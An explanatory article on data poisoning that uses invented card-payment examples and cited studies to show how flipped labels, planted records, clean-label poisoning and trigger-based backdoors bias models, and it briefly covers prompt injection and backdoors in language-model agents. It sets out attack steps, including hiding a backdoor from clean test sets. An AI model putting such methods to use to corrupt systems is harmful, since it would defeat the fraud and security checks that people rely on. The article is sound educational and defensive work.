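# How poisoned training data makes AI systems err consistently and learn false patterns

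## What is poisoned training data?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering, adding or removing training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Training data is the set of examples from which a model learns a rule for new cases. A fraud detector learns from past payments, a demand-forecasting model from past sales, and a chatbot from text on the web. Corrupted data is a broader term for any training data that misrepresents the world, whether or not anyone intended it to. Research on poisoning is part of adversarial machine learning, a branch of computer security that studies attacks that exploit how these systems learn from data.

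### How a model learns from labelled examples

Fraud detectors, spam filters and many forecasting systems rely on supervised learning. The training algorithm receives examples, each with features (the recorded facts of the case) and a label (the answer attached to it). It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how features turn into an output, so as to make the average error on those examples as small as it can:

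L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example i, yᵢ for its label, θ for the parameters and f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's output. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between output and label. The task is classification if the label is a category and regression if it is a number, such as next week's demand.

The formula measures a model's error only against the labels, not against what really happened. If a stolen-card payment is labeled "legitimate", scoring it as legitimate counts as correct and scoring it as fraud counts as a mistake.

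Ten invented card payments illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose training has produced a rule that adds 0.1 to a payment's score for every €100 of its amount, and another 0.4 if the payment comes from a device new to the account. The bank flags any payment that scores above a threshold of 0.5.

| Payment | Amount (€) | New device? | Label | Score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | no | legitimate | 0.04 | no |
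| 2 | 90 | no | legitimate | 0.09 | no |
| 3 | 120 | no | legitimate | 0.12 | no |
| 4 | 200 | no | legitimate | 0.20 | no |
| 5 | 300 | no | legitimate | 0.30 | no |
| 6 | 160 | yes | legitimate | 0.56 | yes |
| 7 | 250 | yes | legitimate | 0.65 | yes |
| 8 | 350 | no | fraud | 0.35 | no |
| 9 | 380 | yes | fraud | 0.78 | yes |
| 10 | 450 | yes | fraud | 0.85 | yes |

The decision boundary separates inputs that the model puts in one class from those it puts in the other. In this example, it lies at €500 for a familiar device and at €100 for a new one. The base rate of fraud is its share of all cases, here three in ten (in real payment data it is far lower). Recall is the share of real frauds that the model catches, here two of three. Payment 8, the fraud it misses, is a false negative. Payments 6 and 7 are false positives, harmless cases that the model flags, so the false positive rate is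 two in seven. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud, here two of four.

Accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, is 70%. A rule that never flagged anything would also reach 70%, so accuracy alone can make a useless detector look good. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.57.

All these figures depend on the threshold. At 0.25, the bank would catch all three frauds but also flag three honest customers. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. In the table, the fraud scores higher in 19 of the 21 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. For regression, the usual measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome.

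Suppose someone changes the label of payment 9 from "fraud" to "legitimate". If fraud counts as 1, legitimate counts as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, the model's score of 0.78 gives a loss of about 0.05 with the true label and 0.61 with the false one, more than twelve times as much. The algorithm can reduce that loss only by changing the parameters that produce the score, and the model uses the same parameters to score every other payment.

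### What separates poisoning from its neighbours

A bank's import script might mistakenly swap the codes for "disputed" and "settled" in one month of records, or a dishonest employee might swap them deliberately. The two training sets would be identical, and the same algorithm with the same settings would produce the same model from both. The learning algorithm uses only the data, so intent does not affect what the model learns. Intent does matter to courts and to investigators, who need to know who had access and whether to expect more tampering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes accidental flaws because its subject is attacks, although both can do the same harm to a model.

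Deliberate poisoning tends to affect different examples than accidental errors do, because an attacker can choose the ones that do the most damage. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how much harm untargeted errors do. They trained classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and replaced randomly chosen labels with random wrong ones. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear method, fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

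In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the trained model misjudges it, without changing the training data or the model. A thief who knew the rule behind the table could split a €600 purchase on a familiar device into two of €300, each of which would score 0.30 and pass.

Prompt injection works on language models, which receive instructions and data in one stream of text. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from its operator. This does not change the model's parameters, and the effect normally ends once the text is gone from the model's input. Security specialists speak of "RAG poisoning" when an attacker plants a document in the store that a language model retrieves material from while answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), although no training takes place. *Securing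 AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, classifies the technique as prompt injection.

These boundaries are less firm in a system that keeps learning. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), poisoning can target classifiers that operators retrain on data collected during use. An input that an attacker sends to evade such a classifier may later become a training example.

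### What attackers want

The NIST taxonomy sorts poisoning by the attacker's objective. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model err so often on all kinds of input that its owner can no longer use it. For example, a vandal might scramble labels throughout a bank's fraud archive.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen cases. For example, the detector might clear payments to one particular merchant and treat all other payments as before. Vassilev and colleagues also classify subpopulation poisoning as targeted. It affects a whole subset of cases with shared features, such as first purchases by customers under 25.

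Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a rule that applies only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a poisoned payment-screening model might approve any payment with a certain code in its reference field, however suspicious, but otherwise work normally. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and later the inputs, because someone has to present the trigger. The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model gives the output the attacker wanted.

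Khan and Abusaqer tested a backdoor as well as random label errors. They stamped a small white square on 5% of the training images and relabelled those images as zeros. Logistic regression kept its 90% accuracy on ordinary digits, but it classified 98.6% of other digits as zero when they carried the square. The experiment was small and used simple models, a conspicuous trigger and one fixed random seed, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems. Still, the backdoor hardly affected the linear models' ordinary test scores, whereas random label errors visibly lowered them.

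NIST's categories are widely used, but Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that a single attack can appear under several identifiers, and they combine five NIST entries into one class called data poisoning. Older papers also use NIST's terms differently. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) uses "availability" to refer to false positives and "integrity" to refer to false negatives. Under that scheme, an attack that makes a filter block one competitor's bid is a targeted availability attack, while NIST would count it as an integrity violation.

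### How attackers change the data

The simplest method is label flipping, which replaces correct labels with wrong ones and leaves the examples unchanged, as with payment 9. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker may need to flip a large share of the training labels to degrade a model generally, but label flipping works well against a few chosen targets.

An attacker can instead change the features. For example, they could rewrite the amounts on fraud records so that every small fraud looks like a large one. The label "fraud" would still be correct in each row, but the data would mislead the model about small payments. This is clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example has a label that looks right. It suits situations where outsiders supply the examples and someone else labels them. Malware detection is the standard example, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence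 service, and antivirus tools then label it.

Inserting records requires no access to existing ones. Someone with no access to a bank's archive can still add records to it by making payments, just as anyone can add to a spam filter's training set by sending email. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups fabricated records with attacks that alter features and labels together, and puts most backdoors in that group.

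Deletion gets less attention, and NIST's definition of data poisoning mentions only inserting and modifying data. But removing a row can mislead a model as much as adding one. Without payment 8, every fraud in the table comes from a new device, so a model trained on the other nine rows has no evidence that fraud also happens on familiar devices.

### From spam filters to language models

Spam filters were an early target because they learn from messages that strangers send. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, published by Virus Bulletin in 2006, describes tests from 2004 in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006, so the date of the first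 attack depends on what counts as one.

The 2008 experiment by Nelson and colleagues is easier to follow in detail, because the filter they attacked, SpamBayes, rests on counting. For each word w it computes a raw spam score

P(w) = H·S(w) / [H·S(w) + S·H(w)]

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and S(w) and H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. The filter smooths these word scores, combines the most telling ones into a score for the whole message, and by default treats a message above 0.9 as spam, one up to 0.15 as legitimate and anything between as unsure.

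The attack consisted of spam messages, correctly labelled as spam, that contained many words likely to occur in legitimate mail. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, an uncommon word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message has a raw spam score of 1/21, or about 0.05. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word raises its score to about 0.83. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that, in the researchers' judgement, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter.

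Nelson and colleagues point out that the 1% figure needs care because their attack messages were very long. When these made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words and other tokens as the whole original training set.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, moved the subject from word counts to optimisation. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Their attack treats poisoning as one optimisation problem wrapped around another:

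choose x to maximise L_val(θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(D + x)

The inner problem is ordinary training on the clean data D plus one added point x. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the x that makes the trained model err most on a separate validation set. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, reports that one such point was enough to raise the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, 1,600 random label flips lowered logistic regression's accuracy by seven points. The comparison gives some idea of how much deliberate choice can add, although the set-ups differ and a single point presumably has such a large effect only in a small training set. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data, which makes the result a worst case.

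Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for neural networks, so researchers approximate it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) traces these approximations from a 2017 method that worked on a single-layer network to targeted attacks on models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Backdoors first appeared in the literature in 2017 with BadNets, which attacked image classifiers using a small patch as the trigger.

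Language models need far more training data than earlier systems did. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Developers can gather that much only by drawing on a great many sources, most of which they do not control. This first stage of training needs no separate labels. The model learns to predict the missing or following piece of a text from the rest, so whoever writes the text supplies both the features and the labels. In later stages, the model learns from example instructions and from human ratings of its answers, and an attacker might reach the data used in each of these stages too.

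## Why are the resulting errors consistent rather than random?

A fraud detector's score for a payment depends on how often similar payments are labeled "fraud" in the training data. If wrong labels change that frequency, the scores of all similar payments shift in the same direction, and a short formula predicts the size of the shift.

### What a model learns from flipped labels

Take 100 past payments with identical features, of which 70 were fraud. The model cannot tell them apart, so it must give all of them one score s. With the squared loss used earlier for payment 9, the average loss is

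0.7 × (1 − s)² + 0.3 × s²

This is lowest at s = 0.70, the share of the 100 payments labeled "fraud". The logarithmic loss that logistic regression uses is lowest at the same point. Given enough data, a model flexible enough to score each kind of payment separately will therefore reproduce the label frequencies.

Let h(x) be the true probability that a case with features x is positive (here, fraud). Let a(x) be the chance that a positive label flips to negative, and b(x) the chance that a negative label flips to positive. A case can end up with a positive label in two ways. Either it is positive and keeps its label, which has probability (1 − a(x))·h(x), or it is negative and its label flips, which has probability b(x)·(1 − h(x)). The model learns the sum of the two:

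h'(x) = (1 − a(x) − b(x))·h(x) + b(x)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, 2016) and Cannings, Fan and Samworth (*Classification with imperfect training labels*, 2018) use this relationship to work out when wrong labels change a classifier's decisions. Menon et al. assume that the two flip rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, h'(x) equals b(x) whatever the true probability, so the labels carry no information about the case.

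### Equal flips and one-sided flips

Suppose both labels flip at the same rate r. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides of the formula gives

h'(x) − 0.5 = (1 − 2r) × (h(x) − 0.5)

As long as r is below one half, 1 − 2r is positive, so h' lies on the same side of 0.5 as h. The scores move towards 0.5 but do not cross it, so a threshold of 0.5 produces the same decisions as before. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds even if r differs from case to case, provided it is the same for both labels and stays below one half. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent h'.

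Flipping labels in only one direction changes which payments the bank flags. Suppose 40% of fraud labels become "legitimate" and no others change. If h(x) is the true probability that a payment is fraud, the probability under the poisoned labels is h'(x) = 0.6 × h(x). The bank flags a payment only if h'(x) exceeds 0.5, which requires h(x) to be above 0.833. A payment with a true probability of 0.70 scores 0.42 and passes, as does every other payment between 0.5 and 0.833.

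| True fraud probability | Score, 20% of both labels flipped | Score, 40% of fraud labels flipped | Score, 40% of legitimate labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.58 (flag) |
| 0.55 | 0.53 (flag) | 0.33 | 0.73 (flag) |
| 0.70 | 0.62 (flag) | 0.42 | 0.82 (flag) |
| 0.90 | 0.74 (flag) | 0.54 (flag) | 0.94 (flag) |

In the last column, the bank flags every payment with a true fraud probability above 0.167, so many honest customers have their payments stopped.

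Within each column, the scores still rise with the true probability. A bank that knew that 40% of its fraud labels were missing could lower its threshold to 0.30 and get its original decisions back, but banks rarely know the rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that learning algorithms often need an upper bound on the share of wrong labels and describes how to estimate that bound from data when every label flips with the same probability.

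### Flips that affect one kind of case

The formula applies separately to each x, so flips in one part of the data need not affect the rest. Suppose an attacker changes 40% of the fraud labels on gift-card purchases and leaves all other records alone. A gift-card purchase with a true fraud probability of 0.70 scores 0.42 and passes, while an electronics purchase with the same probability still scores 0.70 and the bank flags it. Every later gift-card purchase of the same kind will also pass, so a thief who finds the gap can keep using it.

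Lowering the threshold no longer repairs the damage, because the flips have changed how the cases rank. A gift-card purchase with a true fraud probability of 0.80 scores 0.48, below an electronics purchase that scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.30 would restore the right decisions on gift cards, but the bank would also flag electronics purchases that are 70% likely to be honest.

This attack requires few changes. If 80 of the 1,000 frauds in an archive of 100,000 payments involve gift cards, the attacker has to alter 32 labels, or 0.032% of the total. The damage depends on the share of labels flipped among similar cases, which can be high even when the overall share is low.

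The error will be confined entirely to gift-card purchases only if the model can treat them separately from other payments. The rule in the first section's table used only the amount and the device. If the bank refitted that rule to the altered labels, the scores of gift-card purchases would fall, but so would those of other payments with similar amounts and devices.

### Random flips when fraud is rare

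Equal flip rates leave decisions at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged, but they can still do a lot of harm when one class is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 transactions are fraud, and 5% of all labels are flipped at random. Of the 1,000 frauds, 50 become "legitimate" and 950 keep their label. Of the 99,000 legitimate transactions, 4,950 become "fraud". The data now has 5,900 transactions labelled "fraud", of which 4,950 (84%) are legitimate.

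Banks usually need a threshold far below 0.5, because few payments are more likely than not to be fraud. If missing a fraud costs 19 times as much as an unnecessary check, the cheapest policy is to check every payment with a fraud probability above 0.05. After the flips, however, h'(x) = 0.9 × h(x) + 0.05, so even a payment with no chance of being fraud scores 0.05. Every payment with any chance of being fraud scores above the threshold, so the bank checks nearly all of them.

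Under the general rule given by Menon and colleagues, the bank would have to use a threshold of t + r × (1 − 2t), which is 0.095 in this example, to reproduce the decisions of a threshold t on clean data. The correction is zero only at t = 0.5. In fraud detection, one type of error matters more than the other. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), most methods for handling wrong labels neglect such settings and aim at overall accuracy.

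Randomly flipped labels also make it harder to learn from a limited sample. Suppose a bank compares two groups of 1,000 payments each, one with 5% fraud and the other with 1%. With correct labels, it can expect about 50 fraud labels in the riskier group and 10 in the safer one. If 5% of the labels are flipped, it can expect about 95 and 59. The gap shrinks only from 40 to 36, but its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies by chance, rises from about 7.6 to 11.9. The bank would need about three times as many records to tell the groups apart with the same confidence.

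A very flexible model may also treat chance clusters of wrong labels as real patterns. Suppose a decision tree sorts the 99,000 legitimate payments into 33,000 groups of three. The chance that at least two payments in a group carry a false "fraud" label is about 0.7%, so the tree would wrongly classify about 240 groups as fraud. Once trained, it would flag every new payment that falls into one of those groups. These groups arise by chance, so a fresh sample would produce different ones, whereas every fresh sample from the source with the altered gift-card labels would contain the same gap.

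### Bias against variance

Statisticians separate these two kinds of error. Let s be the score a model gives to a certain kind of case, and imagine training the model many times on new samples from the same source. The average squared distance between s and the true probability h is then

average of (s − h)² = (average of s − h)² + variance of s

The first term on the right is the squared bias, the part of the error that all the trained models share. The variance measures how widely their scores scatter around their average. For the gift-card purchases with a true fraud probability of 0.70, the average score is 0.42, so the bias is −0.28. If the model estimates the score from n similar records, the variance is 0.42 × 0.58 / n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the bias stays at −0.28.

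More data from the same source therefore makes the model more likely to make the wrong decision. With 10 similar records, there is about a 20% chance that more than half are labeled "fraud" by luck, and the model then correctly flags the purchase. With 100 records, the chance is about 4%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a million.

Retraining on the same records does not help either, because the label frequencies stay the same. Nor does averaging several models trained on those records. If three of them give scores of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.43, their average is still 0.42. Averaging reduces variance, and the models share the bias. (Models trained on separate parts of the data are a different matter, since a few poisoned records then reach only some of them.)

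*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves that flawed labels can produce a consistent error in a simple linear model. Half of the labels are correct, and the other half contain a small error that depends on a feature irrelevant to the task. As the amount of data grows, the model converges to a rule that gives weight to the irrelevant feature. The same happens if the developer trains on a random subset. The error disappears only if the developer trains on a clean subset that also keeps growing.

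An experiment with medical images gives some idea of how large such an error floor can be. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, studied a common way to save money on expert labels. A large model that links images to text (in most of their tests, one called BiomedCLIP) labels many images cheaply, and a smaller network then learns from these labels and a few expert ones. The large model tends to err in the same way on similar images. The researchers describe the smaller network's error as

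R = α / (n_g + λ·n_w)^β + δ / (1 + γ·n_g)^ρ + ε

Here n_g is the number of expert labels, n_w is the number of machine labels, and λ is the value of a machine label relative to an expert one. δ is the size of the labeller's systematic error, and ε is the error that no classifier could avoid. The remaining letters are constants that set how fast each term shrinks. Machine labels appear only in the first term, the variance, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the second term, which shrinks only when experts label more images.

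Xu and his co-authors tested this on images of tissue samples with six networks, the largest of which had 11 times as many parameters as the smallest. When machine labels dominated the training data, all six reached an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865, so using a bigger network did not overcome the labeller's mistakes. Once about 100 expert labels were available, adding machine labels lowered the AUC by up to 0.10. Nobody poisoned these labels, but a model trained on an attacker's systematic errors would face the same kind of limit on its accuracy.

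### Random and structured noise

Researchers call wrong labels "noise", and for years the best-known experiments suggested that neural networks could tolerate a lot of it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with four convolutional layers, a design suited to images, still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network exceeded 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

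Counting the labels explains the MNIST result. If an image of a 3 appears once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one, about ten of the random labels will also be "3". The right answer has about 11 of the 101 labels, and each of the nine wrong answers has about ten. The right answer is still the most common, and the wrong labels roughly cancel out because they push the network in nine different directions. The remaining signal is weak, so the network needs more clean examples as the noise rises. It needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

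Rolnick and colleagues also tried wrong labels that favoured particular classes. Accuracy hardly fell until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. This doesn't show that networks tolerate structured errors in general, because the wrong label depended only on the digit's class and not on the individual image. No style of 3 received more wrong labels than another. The researchers also kept all the clean examples and added noisy ones, whereas an attacker who flips labels replaces correct labels with wrong ones.

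Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, calculated how much label noise of each type an ideal classifier can tolerate. If wrong labels are spread evenly over c classes, its accuracy holds until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. If all the mislabeled examples in a class get the same wrong label, the limit is 50% however many classes there are. They found no such safe level for noise that depends on the features of the individual example.

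In tests on artificial data with two features and up to ten classes, the most harmful noise affected points far from any decision boundary, where the correct class was most obvious, and changed their labels to the next most likely class. Mislabeling only 10% or 20% of the data this way significantly lowered a neural network's accuracy. A plausible reason is that a cluster of wrong labels far from a boundary can create a new boundary where none should exist, while wrong labels near a boundary fall on cases that were already doubtful.

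Results on photographs were less clear-cut. Oyen and her co-authors trained networks on CIFAR-10 using four methods designed to cope with wrong labels. At 20% noise, class-dependent and image-dependent noise gave results less than two percentage points apart. At 40%, image-dependent noise did more damage in 11 of 12 comparisons, usually by a few points.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, from 2025, found a much larger gap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 61.65% with random wrong labels and 33.39% with systematic ones. The paper attributes the difference to gradients, the adjustments that each training example makes to the model's parameters. Random wrong labels push the parameters in many directions, so their effects average out, while systematic ones all push the same way. At low noise levels, the model was also robust to systematic errors.

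Systematic label errors can harm a model more or less than random ones. Xu and colleagues compared BiomedCLIP's labels with labels that were wrong equally often but at random. Networks trained on BiomedCLIP's labels did worse than those trained on the random errors by 0.09 to 0.11 AUC on tissue samples and by 0.08 to 0.20 on images of skin lesions, but better by 0.03 to 0.04 on chest X-rays with 15 possible findings. The X-ray labels separated normal from abnormal images only coarsely, but they still carried some information about each disease, which random errors would have destroyed. The effect of a systematic error therefore depends on how much useful information the wrong labels retain about the right ones. An attacker who chooses the wrong labels can make sure they retain none.

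Wrong labels in real data tend to follow patterns even without an attacker. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that some items are harder to label than others and that some annotators are consistently less reliable, although much research treats labelling errors as purely random.

### Why some classifiers lose more than others

The random-flip experiment by Khan and Abusaqer also covered a third classifier, lower flip rates and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

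| Data | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Drop at 5% flipped | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
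| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The drops are in percentage points. With a single random seed and 2,000 test images, differences of less than a point could easily be chance. Chance could therefore explain all of the random forest's losses, as well as the odd result that the linear support vector machine (SVM) lost slightly less on Fashion-MNIST at 20% than at 10%. The gap between the forest and the two linear models is too large and too regular to dismiss as chance.

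Khan and Abusaqer measured this gap but did not test what causes it. It probably comes from how the models use their examples. A linear model has one weight per pixel for each class and uses these weights to score every image, so a single wrong label affects the scores of all images. In logistic regression, the most obvious mislabellings also affect the weights most. The loss on an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives that label a probability of 50%, but 4.6 if the image clearly shows something else and the model gives the label 1%.

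A random forest limits the effect of a wrong label. Each of its 100 trees learns from a different random sample of the training images and splits them into small groups. A tree that memorises a wrong label errs mainly on images that land in the same group, and the other trees, which group the images differently, can outvote it. This works because the flips were random, so the trees' mistakes were mostly variance, which averaging reduces. If the flips had affected most images of one kind, the trees would have given the same wrong answer.

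The form of a model can also turn random label flips into a systematic error. Cannings and colleagues show this with two overlapping classes, one with 90% of the cases and the other with 10%. They flipped 30% of the labels at random. As the data grew, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar training examples, both came close to the best possible error rate of 7.0%. Linear discriminant analysis did not come close to that rate. This older method estimates the centre and size of each class from the labels and assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud.

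In their example, the flips raise the apparent share of the rare class from 10% to 34%, and most cases now labelled as rare belong to the common class. The method's estimate of the rare class's centre therefore moves almost all the way to the common class's centre. Calculating from their set-up with unlimited data gives an error rate of about 8.6%, not much higher than 7.0%, but the share of the rare class that the method catches falls from 46% to about 16%. When the two classes are equally common, the method is robust to such flips.

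Other linear methods have no general guarantee either. Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that flipping labels at random with equal probability can reduce a linear classifier trained with a standard type of loss to little better than guessing. Menon and colleagues cite this result, and their own result for a threshold of 0.5 avoids the problem only by assuming a model that can represent any pattern in the labels.

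An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also do more damage than tests with random flips show. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) attacked a linear classifier by repeatedly flipping whichever label most increased its error on a separate set of examples. With 20% of the labels flipped, its error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. These are worst-case figures, since the classifier had only 100 training examples and the attacker had full knowledge of the data and the algorithm.

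Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that random forests resist poisoning in general. In their backdoor test, the forest classified every MNIST digit with the white square as a zero.

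## How does a model learn a pattern that does not exist?

In Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor test, every training image with a white square was labeled zero, although the square has no connection with that digit. Training gives weight to any feature that lowers the error on the recorded labels, whether or not the feature is actually related to what the label describes.

### How a meaningless feature gains weight

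Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments on file, and 50 of them have the code "K7" in the reference field. All 50 carry the label "legitimate", and no other payment has the code. The bank trains a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from the features and turns the sum into a probability of fraud:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + w·c))

Here z is the evidence from all the other features, c is 1 if the code is present and 0 if it is not, and w is the weight of the code. The algorithm starts with w = 0 and adjusts it step by step against the slope of the total loss. With the logarithmic loss, that slope is

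the sum of (p − y)·c over all payments

where y is 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. A payment without the code has c = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so 99,950 of the 100,000 payments have no direct effect on the weight.

How far the weight falls depends on how much the payments' other features look like fraud. If the 50 payments look ordinary and the model already gives each a fraud probability of 1%, the slope is only 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, because there is hardly any error left to remove. If they look like fraud and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the slope is 50 × 0.9 = 45. In that case, only the code distinguishes these payments from real frauds that otherwise have the same features, so a large negative weight on it removes a lot of error.

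Nothing in the data would stop the weight from falling forever, so developers usually add a penalty on large weights. The table shows the result with a penalty of w²/2 added to the total loss and all other weights held fixed.

| Payments with the code, all labelled "legitimate" | Weight of the code | Score of a new payment that would otherwise score 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that look ordinary | −0.35 | 0.86 |
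| 1 that looks like fraud | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 that look like fraud | −2.33 | 0.47 |
| 50 that look like fraud | −4.51 | 0.09 |

Five records bring the score below a threshold of 0.5, and with 50 the model clears an obvious fraud with confidence.

Clean records can prevent this only if they contain the code. Suppose some genuine payments also have it, look equally suspicious, and turn out to be fraud 90% of the time. About 63 of them would outweigh the 50 false records and keep the score above 0.5. A million more payments without the code would make no difference to the sum. (They can matter indirectly. If the developer adds the penalty to the average loss instead of the total, it counts for more as the dataset grows, and the attacker needs more records.)

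Something similar seems to happen in neural networks. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) followed thousands of examples through training and found that the decision boundary moves far more easily in the sparse space between classes than inside a dense cluster. Relabelling a few points in that space caused large changes to the parameters and shifted the boundary, with little effect on the rest of the model.

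### How a backdoor works

If someone planted the 50 suspicious payments on purpose, the code is a trigger and the rule is a backdoor. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write the training of such a model as the sum of two losses:

θ* minimises [ sum of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over clean records + sum of ℓ(f(T(x); θ), t) over poisoned records ]

T(x) is the record x with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. The attack then proceeds as follows.

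1. The attacker picks a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data and adds it to a few records of the wrong class, along with the label t.
2. The developer trains the model as usual. Ordinary features still predict the labels of the clean records, so the first sum keeps the normal rule in place. Only the trigger predicts the labels of the poisoned records, so the second sum adds an exception to the rule.
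3. The developer tests the model on clean records. None of them contains the trigger, so the test score stays almost the same.
4. The attacker submits a fraud with the trigger, and the model clears it.

The clean records help the attacker in step 2 by confining the false rule to inputs with the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents (language models that can run tools and commands), found that a backdoor stayed hidden only if the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones.

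A more conspicuous trigger does not always make a stronger attack. Suppose the reference field holds a number, and the attacker sets it to 5 in the 50 training records but can send only a 1 later. With the same penalty as before, a weight of −1.47 is enough to bring the training records' scores close to zero. But at a value of 1, that weight lowers a new fraud's score only from 0.90 to 0.68, and the bank still flags it. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical study, describes this trade-off. Poisoned examples with a strong trigger are easy to classify, which can reduce their influence on the model, while a weak trigger may have too little effect on it.

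### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Unlike the attack in the payment example, clean-label poisoning can work without false labels. It exploits how a neural network represents its inputs. The network turns each image into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the last layer uses these numbers to separate the classes. Two photographs that look different to a person can have nearly the same representation.

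*Poison frogs!*, a 2018 paper by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, describes an attack that makes a model misclassify one particular image. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a dog as a fish. They slightly alter a photograph of a fish so that people still see a fish, but the model's representation of it lies next to that of the dog. The altered picture is still correctly labelled "fish". During training, the model's boundary between dogs and fish has to move to put that picture on the fish side, and the dog ends up there too. Because each representation contains so many numbers, a slight tilt of the boundary can move the dog to the fish side and leave nearly all other images on the same side as before.

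As with the payment code, a single example can have a large effect because no clean example occupies the same spot. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, since the attacker never has to alter the dog photograph. But the attacker must know roughly what representation the finished model will use. If training changes it substantially, the fish and the dog may no longer be close together in it, and the attack then fails.

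### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Researchers used to describe the poison in a language model's training text as a percentage, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, a lot for an outsider to plant. The payment example suggests that the percentage may be the wrong measure, since clean data without the trigger hardly counteracts the false rule.

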